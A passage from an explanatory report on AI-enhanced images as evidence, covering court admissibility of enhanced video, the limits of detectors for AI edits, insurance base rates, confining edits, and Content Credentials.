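No published US decision had approved generative enhancement of trial video when Resch wrote his guide for defence lawyers in December 2025. Trial courts publish few of their evidence rulings, so some judges may have admitted such video unnoticed. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the Puloka decision but expected courts to accept similar technology eventually.

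A future defendant could present a much better case than Puloka did. Independent analysts could film people holding phones, wallets and guns, degrade the videos to match the disputed clip, run them through one fixed version of the software and count how often the object changes. At trial, the defence could give the jury the error rate, play the original beside the enhanced version and call an analyst whom the prosecutor could question.

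This would be a serious argument for admission. Courts accept other fallible evidence, such as eyewitness memory, and excluding a well-tested tool could deprive an innocent defendant of a clearer view of the event. Some of the added sharpness may also be real, because software can combine information from several blurred frames. Federal courts might be more receptive than those that follow *Frye*, because under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) they consider testing, peer review, error rates and standards as well as general acceptance.

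But an error rate is measured across many clips, so the analyst still couldn't tell the jury which details in this clip were invented. Even if the software made no mistakes in 100 test clips, its true error rate could be as high as about 3%, or higher still if the disputed clip were darker or more blurred than the test clips. The defence would also need to disclose every version it produced. Otherwise it could run the software ten times with different settings and show the jury only the most favourable result.

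Showing jurors the original alongside the enhanced version is less of a safeguard than it seems. If they can see the disputed object in the original, a conventional enlargement will show it too, without the risk of invented detail. If they can't, they have to trust the software. After seeing a sharp picture of a gun, they may also find it hard to see anything else in the blurry original.

A validated enhancement is therefore best used for limited purposes, such as helping jurors follow movements that the original also shows. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, similarly told KING 5 that AI should serve as a visual aid, like a reconstruction of how an accident might have happened. Courts should not let jurors rely on the enhancement to identify a face or a small object.

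Duane Morris suggests that a court might decide differently if there were no usable alternative to the enhanced video. A party would need the enhancement more then, but the court should be more reluctant to admit it. If the original is very poor, the software has less recorded detail to work from, and if it is missing, there is nothing to check the result against.

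## Detecting alterations when the original is missing

Anyone who has the original photograph can compare it with the edited version. An insurer or a buyer usually has only the edited file, so forensic software has to look for the traces that editing leaves in the pixels. In recent tests, such software did well on pictures that a familiar generative model had processed in full, but it often missed small edits to otherwise unaltered photographs and flagged many ordinary phone photographs as fake.

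### Did AI change it, where, and does it matter?

Someone who asks whether a photograph is fake may want to know whether an AI model processed it, which parts the model changed, or whether any change was material. Software can answer one of these questions without answering the others. Suppose two claimants each ask a generative editor to brighten a photo of a scratched car door, and one editor keeps the scratch while the other paints over it. If both editors regenerate every pixel, a perfect detector would flag both photos as AI-processed, and a perfect map of the changes would cover each entire frame. The insurer could not tell from either result which claimant had lost her evidence, because a door with its scratch painted over looks like an undamaged door.

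A material change can also involve no AI, as when someone uses older retouching software to remove a dent from a photo.

For *ManipShield*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025) labelled the edited regions in 100,000 AI-edited pictures. Annotators compared each picture with its original and drew boxes around changes that a person could perceive. AI editors alter pixels almost everywhere, so a map of every changed pixel would have been useless, and the researchers reasoned that imperceptible changes are unlikely to matter. This rule is sensible for training a detector, but it does not measure whether a change is material to a claim. A bluer sky is easy to perceive and may be irrelevant, while an annotator could overlook the removal of a hairline crack that is the whole basis for the claim.

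### Traces, noise and maps

Many detectors look for traces of generation. Generative models enlarge a small grid into a full picture, which can leave regular patterns in the picture's spatial frequencies. Other detectors feed the picture to a general-purpose vision network and train a simple classifier on the output. A third approach runs the picture through an autoencoder or a diffusion model and measures how much it changes, since pictures generated by such a model tend to change less than camera photographs do. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested all three approaches on phone photographs.

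Older forensic methods look for inconsistent noise. Some pixels on a camera's sensor are slightly more sensitive to light than others, which leaves a faint, fixed pattern in every picture from that camera. A simple model of the recorded picture is

*I* = *I*₀(1 + *K*) + *n*,

where *I*₀ is the light from the scene, *K* is the sensor's pattern and *n* is random noise. An analyst can estimate *K* from other photographs by the same camera and check whether the pattern continues across the disputed one. A patch without it may have come from somewhere else. Compression leaves a grid of small blocks that an analyst can check in the same way.

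A localizer is software that maps suspected edits in an image. It gives each pixel a score, usually from 0 to 1, and marks the pixels that score above a threshold such as 0.5. Researchers commonly grade the map by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the map and the true edit divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect map has an IoU of 1. Suppose an editor repainted 800 pixels and the localizer marks 1,000, of which 400 are correct. Together the two areas cover 1,400 pixels, so the IoU is 400/1,400, or about 0.29.

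None of these methods recovers what the camera recorded. Unlike a restored medical scan, an edited photograph comes without raw measurements to check it against.

### What detectors respond to

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* describes the Inpainting Exchange study, which tested whether detectors recognise generated content or only the autoencoder's faint trace. The study used 30,000 image triplets, each containing a real photograph, a version in which a generative model has filled in one region, and a version with the same generated region but the original pixels everywhere else. A detector that recognises generated content should do about equally well on both edited versions.

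Most detectors did not remain accurate when the surroundings of the altered area were original. The accuracy of two commercial services fell from over 90% to about 55%, where guessing would have given 50%. Corvi2023, a strong research detector, fell from 94% to 55%. Nearly all the additional errors were misses, in which the detector called an altered picture real.

The researchers then separated the possible causes. Corvi2023 flagged 1% of untouched photographs, but 91% of real photographs that had passed through the autoencoder without any generated content being added. It flagged 89% of ordinary edits, but 11% of edits with original surroundings. The detector therefore recognised autoencoder processing fairly well but generated content poorly.

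An edit confined to its region can be both more faithful and harder to detect. On the study's face pictures, restoring the area around the edit raised the average structural similarity to the original from 0.78 to 0.91. The masked composite protects a photograph in the same way, but it also removes the evidence that most of these detectors depend on. An insurer that trusted such a detector could flag a claimant whose app had harmlessly re-encoded her whole picture, and accept a local forgery from someone else.

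Retraining on both kinds of edits helped somewhat. One network trained only on ordinary edits scored 95% on those and 57% on edits with original surroundings. After training on an equal mixture of the two, it scored 89% and 68%. On edits from a model absent from its training, the mixture raised accuracy only from 54% to 58%. Ten times as much training data added about 7.5 percentage points, so the researchers argue that detectors need a different design and not just more examples.

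Most of the study's pictures came from older editing models, and the study could not apply the same test to commercial editors that redraw the whole frame. Those editors should leave traces throughout the image, which may make it easier to detect that one was used, but not that a particular scratch was lost.

### How the size of the edit matters

The Inpainting Exchange study also allows a clean comparison by size, because the generated region is identical in both edited versions. The figures below are for B-Free, a detector designed to avoid relying on misleading shortcuts, which performed best on edits with original surroundings.

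| Share of the picture edited | Ordinary edits detected | Edits with original surroundings detected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

The size of an edit hardly affects detection when the edit leaves a trace across the whole picture, but when the trace covers only part of it, the detector misses about half of the smallest edits. Repairs to damage would often be even smaller. For example, a 300-pixel scratch in a 12-megapixel photograph covers 0.0025% of the picture.

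Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, found a similar pattern with three detectors trained only on fully synthetic images. The detectors used the vision networks ResNet-50 CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, and the test contained about 337,000 locally edited images and 31,000 real ones. All three performed near chance when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture and improved substantially above 20%. DINOv3 roughly matched its performance on fully synthetic images only when the edit covered about 65% of the picture.

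Results also varied by editing model. DINOv3 had an AUC of 0.88 (0.5 is chance) on edits by LaMa, an older model, but only 0.43 on edits by Adobe Firefly and 0.41 to 0.45 on edits by three versions of FLUX.1. Pandolfini and colleagues partly attribute this to the better image quality of newer models. But the LaMa edits covered 56% of the picture on average and the Firefly and FLUX.1 edits only 5.5%, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to image quality and how much to the size of the edits.

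Shrinking the images is another likely reason that detectors miss small edits. Pandolfini and colleagues shrank each picture to the size their networks accept, and several common detectors take images of only 224 by 224 pixels. Reducing a 12-megapixel photograph to that size merges about 240 original pixels into each new one, which would remove most of the fine noise that might distinguish a repainted patch.

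### Edits by newer models

In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 detectors, including their own, on pictures in which recent models had removed or replaced an object or filled in a region. The models included FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image-Edit, Step1X-Edit, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. Detectors that had scored 91% to 96% on an older benchmark of fully synthetic images scored 43% to 67% on these local edits.

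The set contained more edited pictures than real ones, which lowers the raw accuracy of a detector that labels most pictures real. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on real and edited pictures, so guessing scores 50%. By that measure, the 17 detectors averaged between 50% and 71%.

The results behind those averages vary widely between editors. The detector ForgeLens reached 93% on edits by GPT-Image 2 but 50% on edits by FLUX-Fill. PROBE, the best detector overall, reached 92% on Qwen-Image-Edit and 62% on Step1X-Edit. An insurer seldom knows which editor a claimant used, so it could not choose the right detector for each photo.

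Training on newer images did not solve the problem of detecting local edits. Jiang and colleagues retrained a detector called UniFD on fully synthetic pictures from a modern generator. Its accuracy on other fully synthetic pictures rose from 50% to 79%, but its balanced accuracy on local edits rose only from 50% to 53%.

Training directly on edited pictures works better. Xu and colleagues built a collection of more than 450,000 edits by 25 models and used it to train a detector, ManipShield. It was about 97% accurate on editors in its training data and 81% to 83% on four others, including Nano Banana and GPT-Image. These are the most encouraging results for modern instruction-based editors, but they suggest that accuracy will fall whenever a new editor appears. The edits were also deliberate changes to things such as objects, backgrounds and text, not accidental repairs to damage.

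### Finding the altered region

A map of the edit would be more useful to an insurer than a single score, because an examiner could compare the marked area with the written claim. *COCO-Inpaint* (Yan, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested five localizers, which produce such maps, on edits by six generative models. The maps were graded by pixel F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that were edited with the share of edited pixels that were marked. When training and test pictures came from the same editing model, the best localizer scored 90%. When trained on edits from one model and tested on edits from all six, no localizer averaged above 25%.

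Training on several editors improved results on a new one. Small edits remained difficult. When they covered less than a fifth of the picture, some localizers often returned an almost empty map. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026) also reports large drops in performance on 231,000 edits by instruction-based editors, which need no predefined mask.

ManipShield marks altered regions with boxes instead of pixel-level outlines. Its boxes had an average IoU of 0.70 to 0.72 on unfamiliar editors. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not specially trained for the task, scored 0.22 over the whole test. A box is easier to get right than an exact outline, and would often be precise enough to direct an examiner to a car door or a patch of skin.

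Beautification is also hard to detect because its results look normal. In *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made pairs of edits that replaced the same object in the same photograph, once with something that suited the scene and once with something meant to look wrong, such as a traffic barrier in place of a chair at a formal dining table. The collection contains 47,747 pairs, made from 6,500 photographs with four editors.

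The researchers tested nine localizers on three groups of photographs, which gave 27 comparisons. The localizers did worse on the plausible edits in 26 of them. The difference persisted when the paired edits had similar areas or changed the pixels by similar amounts. Absolute performance was also poor, with a best average IoU of 0.27 for plausible edits.

A check by three experts supports the idea that localizers partly react to strange content. All nine localizers did better on the odd edit than on the plausible one in the 372 of 500 pairs where the intended oddity was visible. Only three did better on the edit meant to be odd in the other 128 pairs, where the editor had failed to produce the oddity.

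Zhuang and colleagues did not test repairs to damage, but smooth paint and clear skin look ordinary. The same weakness could harm people whose genuine pictures look unusual. On 500 unedited photographs of scenes that looked strange because of perspective or viewpoint, the localizers marked at least one pixel as edited in 1.8% to 100% of the pictures. A real dent with an odd reflection might also attract suspicion.

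### What people notice

Human reviewers are not a dependable substitute. In the Inpainting Exchange study, 153 people judged pictures one at a time as real or AI-edited. They correctly identified 71.6% of the real photographs, 63.8% of the ordinary edits and 56.2% of the edits that kept the original pixels outside the edited region. The gap between the two kinds of edit was 15.5 percentage points for faces but only 0.6 points for indoor scenes, perhaps because people readily notice when an autoencoder has distorted an eye or a mouth outside the edited region.

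Professional experience helped radiologists detect synthetic X-rays less than one might expect. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a 2026 summary from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries judged 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set that included images made with ChatGPT, without knowing the study's purpose. When asked afterward whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% identified the AI-generated images.

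Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they averaged 75% accuracy. Individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92% and did not correlate with years of experience. Four AI models scored between 57% and 85%. Mickael Tordjman, who led the study, said that synthetic X-rays often look "too perfect", with overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines. These features resemble beautification, although the images were entirely synthetic. A real patient's X-ray with one erased fracture would give a radiologist far fewer clues.

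The drop from 75% to 41% should not be taken literally, because the first figure is a share of correct judgements and the second is a share of radiologists. The comparison still suggests that people find more when they know to look, and a claims handler or a doctor is not usually warned.

In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) did not warn their reviewers either. They used AI agents to turn 47 genuine financial documents into 134 forged ones for three fictitious loan applicants. The agents changed names, addresses and account or tax numbers but kept every amount and date. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's documents and wrote down any concerns.

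The reviewers made 132 judgements, of which 115 were "clear". Only 14 of the 132 (10.6%) gave a reason that pointed to an actual edit, and all 14 concerned mismatched or unlinked identifiers, such as two different account numbers in one statement. None of the visual complaints identified an edit. For example, reviewers thought the backgrounds of some savings statements looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands.

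The study had only three reviewers and no genuine documents for comparison, so it can't give a general detection rate or show how often such reviewers accuse honest applicants. Scam.ai, a company named on the paper, may also have an interest in the result, although some of the authors are independent researchers. The finding about visual complaints is more useful than the 10.6%, because it shows how easily a suspicious reviewer can misinterpret a normal feature. Checking facts against each other worked better, so it may help a claims handler to compare a photo with the repair invoice before studying the photo's texture.

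Neither the X-ray study nor the loan study tested beautified photographs. Their accuracies can't predict how often an adjuster would notice a missing scratch.

### Ordinary phone photographs

A detector must also avoid flagging genuine photographs as fake, and phones make that difficult. Von Stryk and Keuper collected references to about 935,000 smartphone photographs from the web, then ran 11 detectors on a sample of 9,115 and a slower one on 738. The share flagged as fake depended heavily on each detector's threshold.

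A detector scores each picture and flags those above a chosen threshold. The researchers set each threshold so that false alarms and misses were equally common on a chosen set of test images. When that set contained older AI images, UnivFD (which Jiang and colleagues call UniFD) flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs. When it contained modern AI images, UnivFD flagged 39.1% of the same photographs. The older threshold looked safe only because UnivFD also missed almost all images from modern generators at that setting.

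With thresholds based on modern images, the 12 detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the phone photographs. The detector that flagged the fewest did worse than chance at separating modern AI images from real ones. A vendor's false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the vendor also states the threshold, the kind of genuine pictures tested, and the share of current AI edits the detector catches at that threshold.

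Some of these alarms may have been correct, because the researchers identified phone photographs mainly from the camera details in each file, and an edited picture can keep those details. This is unlikely to explain rates as high as 91%, particularly as many of the detectors also flagged most pictures in laboratory collections of real photographs.

Phone processing could plausibly cause false alarms, but the evidence is mixed. Many phones process photographs with neural networks, which could leave traces like those of a generator. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper, makes this argument and reports that iPhone images significantly reduced most detectors' accuracy in a small test. But in the larger test, phones with heavier AI processing caused more false alarms for only two detectors, fewer for four, and no clear change for the other six. Almost none of the photographs came from phones released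 after 2020, so the effect of the newest cameras remains unknown.

Those cameras also complicate the label "AI-edited". Von Stryk and Keuper count a picture as real if a camera captured a physical scene, however heavily the phone processed it, and as fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. The rule works for ordinary noise removal but becomes unclear when a phone's AI zoom invents the letters on a distant number plate, because the picture is then both a camera capture and partly synthetic. Masud and colleagues point out that social media platforms already label pictures that people edited with generative AI, although an unlabelled picture straight from the camera may contain invented content too.

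An insurer that asks claimants whether they used AI could therefore get a truthful "no" about a picture that AI has altered. The insurer would learn more by asking which app took the picture, which zoom or night mode was on, and what the claimant did to the file afterwards.

### Ten thousand claims

Even a much better detector would produce many false alarms if altered photographs were rare. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims with one photograph each, and 2% of the photographs are altered. The detector catches 90% of the altered photographs and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones.

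- Of the 200 altered photographs, the detector flags 180 and misses 20.
- Of the 9,800 genuine photographs, it wrongly flags 490.
- The insurer therefore sees 670 flags, of which 180, or 27%, are right.

A picture without a flag has only a 0.2% chance of being altered, although it had just a 2% chance before the test.

The result depends on all three assumptions. The last row of the table uses the highest detection rate that von Stryk and Keuper measured on modern AI images when they allowed 5% false alarms. Their test images were not insurance photographs, so the row is only an illustration.

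| Pictures altered | Altered pictures caught | Genuine pictures flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 13.5% | 5% | 27 | 490 | 5% |

Harmless editing makes a flag even less informative. Suppose that the edits to the 200 altered photographs all added or removed damage, and that another 1,000 claimants used a generative editor to brighten their pictures without affecting the damage shown. If the detector also flags 90% of the brightened pictures, it produces 180 flags for material changes, 900 for harmless brightening and 440 for untouched photographs. More than two-thirds of the 1,520 flags would correctly indicate AI editing, but only 12% would be for material changes.

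How much a second detector helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the original example, a second detector with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would confirm 162 of the 180 correct flags and about 25 of the 490 false ones. About 87% of the doubly flagged pictures would then be altered. But two detectors that both respond to the autoencoder's trace, or to the same phone processing, will tend to flag the same genuine photographs. If their mistakes overlapped completely, the share of altered pictures would stay at 27%.

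## Confining an edit and recording what it changed

Some safeguards work with existing image editors without retraining. A developer can limit which part of the picture the editor may change, have a model choose settings for ordinary brightness and colour tools instead of generating pixels, or attach a record of what changed. Limiting the area suits requests about one part of the picture, while the ordinary tools suit requests to brighten a whole photograph. A record doesn't stop the editor from damaging the picture, but an insurer could learn from it that a scratch has disappeared.

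### Restoring the original at each step

A masked composite pastes the original pixels back after the editor has finished. Blended diffusion does this repeatedly while the model is still generating, so the model can fit the new content to its surroundings. Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried (2021), in *Blended Diffusion for Text-driven Editing of Natural Images*, introduced it for a model that worked directly on pixels. The user supplies a mask *m*, which is 1 where the edit may happen and 0 elsewhere. Each step then has three parts:

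1. The model removes some noise from the whole picture, guided by the request. The result is *x*_fg.
2. The software takes the original photograph and adds the amount of noise that belongs to this step. The result is *x*_bg.
3. The software combines the two as *x* = *m* · *x*_fg + (1 − *m*) · *x*_bg.

The join may look awkward at first, but the next step smooths it. By the end no noise remains, and the area outside the mask matches the original.

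The researchers had first tried penalizing changes to the background. With a penalty weight of 100, the entire picture changed. A weight of 1,000 preserved the background only roughly, and with a weight of 10,000 the model failed to make the edit and still didn't preserve the background perfectly. Putting the original background back directly removed the need to balance making the edit against preserving the background.

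Latent diffusion models, which include most leading editors, lose this exact preservation. *Blended Latent Diffusion* (Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski, 2022) blended the encoded pictures instead of the pixels. That was much faster, but the autoencoder visibly altered faces and text outside the mask. The latent grid was also eight times coarser in each direction, so an edit inside a thin mask could have little or no effect. Pasting the original pixels back left noticeable seams, and a standard method of hiding seams changed the colours of the edit. Adjusting the model's weights separately for each photograph gave the best results.

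Bradbury and Zhong (2025), in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, measured how far such errors can spread in FLUX's autoencoder. Each position in the latent grid nominally covers 8 by 8 pixels, but they calculate that it can influence an area 536 pixels across. Most of the influence stays near the centre, though in one of their examples the background deteriorated far from the mask. Their small add-on network reduced errors around the mask's edge by up to 53% and increased computation by about 3.5%.

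Even with this correction, the decoder generates every pixel, so it is safer for evidence to paste the original pixels back outside the edited area at the end. This may leave a seam, but a visible seam shows a reviewer where the edit stops.

### Deciding where a request applies

Someone who types "remove the bin" doesn't draw a mask, so the software has to find the target region. He and colleagues do this inside the editor with a method called task-aware localization, which treats adding, removing and replacing an object differently:

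1. The software measures how strongly each image token responds to the relevant words of the request, which gives a rough and noisy map.
2. It uses the map to split the tokens into "edited" and "unedited" groups and averages the internal features of each group. It then reassigns every token to the group it resembles more.
3. To remove a bin, it looks for the region in the source photograph, where the bin is. To add one, it looks in the picture being generated, because the source contains no bin. To replace one object with another, it combines both regions.
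4. It keeps the largest connected region, fills small holes and expands the edge.
5. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of the 28 denoising steps, it replaces everything outside the region with the encoded source, mixed with the right amount of noise.

The researchers tested the method on EdiVal-Bench, which contains 572 real images and nine types of request. The benchmark's consistency score measures how well the editor preserved objects and background that the request did not concern. The table also includes GRAG, another method that needs no training.

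| Editor | Following the request | Consistency elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 70.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with GRAG | 67.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with task-aware localization | 71.2 | 94.4 |
| Step1X-Edit | 59.1 | 94.0 |
| Step1X-Edit with GRAG | 59.6 | 94.6 |
| Step1X-Edit with task-aware localization | 60.8 | 94.8 |

On Qwen-Image-Edit, task-aware localization closed about 43% of the gap to a perfect consistency score. The score for following requests did not fall, so the gain does not come from leaving images nearly unchanged. Step1X-Edit improved much less, perhaps because it already preserved more of the original image.

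The method makes over-edits less likely but does not rule them out. After step 15 the network can again change every part of the picture for 13 more steps, and then the decoder redraws all the pixels. The researchers stopped the replacements at step 15 because later ones produced artifacts near the edges of objects. When Qwen-Image-Edit had shifted the viewpoint, the restored parts sometimes didn't line up with the rest of the picture, and the result looked like two pictures stitched together. The consistency score is an average, so it can't show whether a hairline scratch survived.

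### Where confinement fails

Confining an edit to a region does not protect details inside that region. Suppose the claimant wants to remove a sticker that touches the scratch on her car door. The mask has to cover a little of the paint around the sticker, including part of the scratch, and the editor may repaint that part too.

A badly drawn mask can cause a different error. In a *GeoRemover* (2025) example, the mask covered only part of a bottle, and the model completed the object and produced an extra bottle. The paper suggests widening the mask or using better software to draw it. Widening would prevent the extra bottle, but near a scratch it would also let the model repaint more of the door. *OSOR* (2026) handles imperfect masks by letting the model predict the region to remove. This is convenient for ordinary photographs but less suitable for evidence, because the user's outline no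 longer strictly limits the edit.

Objects also affect their surroundings, and *DORS* (2026) reports cases in which the editor removed an object but left its shadow or reflection. *BeyondMasks* (2026) found that reflections in video are harder to remove than shadows because reflections depend on the scene's geometry, its materials and the viewpoint.

Although a leftover shadow spoils a holiday picture, it may be preferable to a clean removal in a photograph used as evidence. The shadow suggests that something once stood there, and the surface beneath it is still the one the camera recorded. For example, a crack in a wall usually remains visible in shade, but an editor that repaints that stretch of wall to remove the shadow may erase the crack. *BeyondMasks* describes the same problem with mixed pixels, which show an object and some of the background behind it. A simple mask treats these pixels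 as if they held no information, so the model generates detail that the camera had already partly captured.

Like the masked composite, confinement cannot help with a request to brighten the whole photograph, because the mask is then 1 everywhere.

### Editing by adjustable settings

For whole-image requests, a model can take the photograph and the request as input but output only settings, such as "exposure +30", which conventional software then applies to the recorded pixels. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *JarvisArt*, trained a model to write a list of edits for Adobe Lightroom, a professional photo editor, choosing from more than 200 operations. Lightroom then carries out the edits.

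For edits to the whole scene, the average pixel difference from versions edited by people was 46% lower for JarvisArt than for GPT-4o, which regenerates the picture. But an AI judge gave GPT-4o the higher score for following the request, 8.7 out of 10 against 7.5.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *IEA*, tested a simpler system with 16 sliders, each running from −100 to 100. They asked 56 people to rank eight edits of each of 50 photographs, including one edit by a human expert. A lower average rank is better.

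| Editor | Method | Following the request | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Manual retouching | 2.91 | 2.87 |
| GPT-Image-1 | Generates pixels | 2.93 | 4.15 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | Generates pixels | 3.26 | 3.74 |
| IEA | Chooses settings | 4.64 | 3.69 |

IEA ranked slightly ahead of the two generative editors for quality but clearly behind them for following the request. Zhu and colleagues attribute the second result partly to very dark, overexposed or black-and-white photographs, where generative editors could plausibly fill in details that no slider could recover. The participants sometimes preferred those pictures, but an insurer or a doctor should not rely on invented detail.

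The two generative editors' pictures also differed more from the expert's version, pixel by pixel, than the unedited photographs did. A slight shift in framing or an overly strong colour change would also increase this difference, so it does not prove that the editors invented much.

Newer systems choose settings more accurately. *FlowTool* (Le, Walton and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates slider values directly instead of writing them as text. On three tests with written requests, its results were 11% to 13% closer to expert edits than those of the best general-purpose AI model that chose settings for the same tools. A version trained to write its settings as text produced a usable plan for only 63% to 82% of requests because of formatting errors. This failure is fairly harmless because a photograph without a usable plan stays unedited.

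None of these studies measured whether damage remained visible. The case for confining an edit to settings rests instead on how the tools work. A tone curve, for example, cannot draw clean paint over a scratch.

### Hiding damage with ordinary tools

Ordinary adjustments can still hide damage. In an example from Le and colleagues, JarvisArt overexposed a photograph of a frog so severely that most of the content disappeared. A smaller error could remove a water stain. Suppose a white ceiling has a brightness of 235 on the 0-to-255 scale and the stain has 215. Multiplying both by 1.2 gives 282 and 258. The file cannot store values above 255, so both become 255 and the stain disappears.

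Colour settings can hide a bruise in a similar way. Suppose healthy skin has red, green and blue values of 200, 160 and 140, and a fading yellowish bruise has 195, 166 and 115. The bruise is visible mainly because its blue value is 25 lower. Setting saturation to its minimum turns the picture grey, and a common formula for the grey value is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. The skin's grey value is then 169.7 and the bruise's is 168.9, a difference nobody would see.

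FlowTool's sliders include separate saturation controls for eight colours, as well as noise reduction and texture, which could soften a rash or a fine scratch. JarvisArt can also adjust a person's skin alone. Both systems learned from retouching meant to make pictures attractive, so they may flatter the subject without generating any new content.

A version for evidence should therefore offer fewer tools, perhaps only exposure and a gentle tone curve for the whole frame. It could also warn the user when an adjustment turns many pixels pure white or black. If the software saves its settings, anyone with the original can reapply them and check that the result matches the edited photograph. That check would catch any change beyond the saved settings, but a person would still need to judge whether those settings had hidden something.

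### How Content Credentials work

Saved settings are useful only if the recipient can trust that they belong to the picture. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for provenance records, which users know as Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the main unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

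To bind the manifest to the picture, the software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the protected data change. It then signs the hash and the statements with a secret key. A recipient's software recalculates the hash and uses a public certificate to check the signature. If someone has repainted a protected part of the picture since the signing, the hashes will not match.

An edit entry names an action, such as a crop or a colour adjustment. It can also include the time, the software, the settings and the area that changed, but most of these details are optional. A valid record could therefore contain little more than "edited".

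Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023. *Dream machine* (2026) lists more recent support in professional cameras from Sony, Nikon and Canon, and in Capture One and Adobe's Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere. Several video editors offer partial support. The list also includes "selected" iPhone models without naming them, so a claimant should not assume that her phone signs its photographs.

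Google Photos has used a simpler label, announced in *More transparency for AI edits in Google Photos* (Fisher, 2024), that shows when someone has edited a picture with Google's AI. Before the announcement, tools such as Magic Editor, Magic Eraser and Zoom Enhance already recorded this in the file's metadata, using a format from the International Press Telecommunications Council. Google also planned to label pictures that combine several shots without generative AI, such as group photographs assembled from the best version of each face. These labels identify the kind of tool but not what it changed, and a buyer on a listing website would not see the label in the seller's app.

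### What a valid signature leaves open

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove a photograph's record. A missing record is weak evidence of deception, because an honest claimant may have lost it by sending the photograph through a messaging app. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests adding a watermark, which holds less information but can survive long enough to reconnect the photograph to a full record stored elsewhere.

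According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications make only two security claims: checking software can detect tampering with the credentials, and it can detect changes to certain parts of the file. Those parts do not necessarily include other metadata, so an insurer should not treat an ordinary date field as verified just because the signature is valid.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a manifest's signature links unchanged statements to a particular key. It does not show that those statements are true. An attacker can replace the manifest with one containing different statements, so the recipient needs to check who signed it. Even a camera's signature cannot establish that a scene is real, since someone can photograph a doctored picture on a screen.

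A signed record can also be true but too vague, like the "edited with AI" label that doesn't show that the edit removed the scratch. A useful record therefore has to include a comparison of the original and edited pictures.

### Mapping the changes to the door

He and colleagues publish maps of the pixels that differ between the original and edited pictures. The maps show Qwen-Image-Edit altering a fox and a woman's appearance when the requests concerned something else. Such a map can be misleading when the request is to brighten the whole picture.

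In the claimant's original, the paint has a brightness of 70 and the scratch 90. The editor brightens the paint to 117 and covers the scratch with the same value. The paint has changed by 47 levels and the scratch by only 27, so a map of the differences would show the missing scratch as the area that changed least.

Software can solve this by separating the brightening from the other changes. It estimates the tone curve that best explains how most pixels changed, then applies that curve to the original. The result predicts a value of 117 for the paint and 137 for the scratch. Subtracting the edited picture from this prediction leaves 0 for the paint and 20 for the scratch, so the scratch stands out.

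The map should also exclude the small errors that an autoencoder makes everywhere. If these errors are typically about 5 levels and follow a bell curve, about 5% of pixels will differ by more than 10 levels by chance. That is roughly 550,000 pixels in a 12-megapixel photograph, compared with about 300 in the scratch. The software should therefore look for connected lines and patches rather than isolated pixels, though a much fainter scratch could still be lost among the errors. The software must also align the pictures first, and one tone curve will not fit if the editor has relit only part of the scene.

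### A useful record

A record for the scratched door might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Original file | A copy of the camera file, with its hash and its signature if it has one |
| Request | "Brighten this photo" |
| Software | Name and version of the editor; it generated new pixels across the whole frame |
| Change map | After allowing for the brightening, a connected line of about 300 pixels on the door differs by about 20 levels |
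| Visible changes | A light scratch on the door is missing; the dirt on the sill is still visible |
| Reviewer | Name and date; compared both pictures at full size and advised using the original |

The change map and the list of visible changes complement each other. The map can draw attention to a faint line that a person might otherwise overlook, but a person can identify the line as a scratch, which the map cannot do. A model trained to describe its own edits could draft the list, though someone should still check it against the pictures. Reviewers for *SABRE* similarly compare each repaired image with the original, then accept it, repair it again or reject it.

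If the claimant writes the record of edits herself, a signature on it shows only that she submitted it. The insurer would do better to collect the original and edited files and compare them itself.

In this case, an insurer that has the original doesn't need the edited picture and should assess the damage from the original, perhaps with a tone curve to make the door easier to see. The record is more useful when the edited copy goes to others without the original, for example to a garage or a court. It also helps when the sender cannot share the original freely because it shows a child's face or a neighbour's number plate. An independent reviewer could then hold the original and confirm that the changes stop at the edge of the face or the plate.

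## Training editors to preserve evidence and report changes

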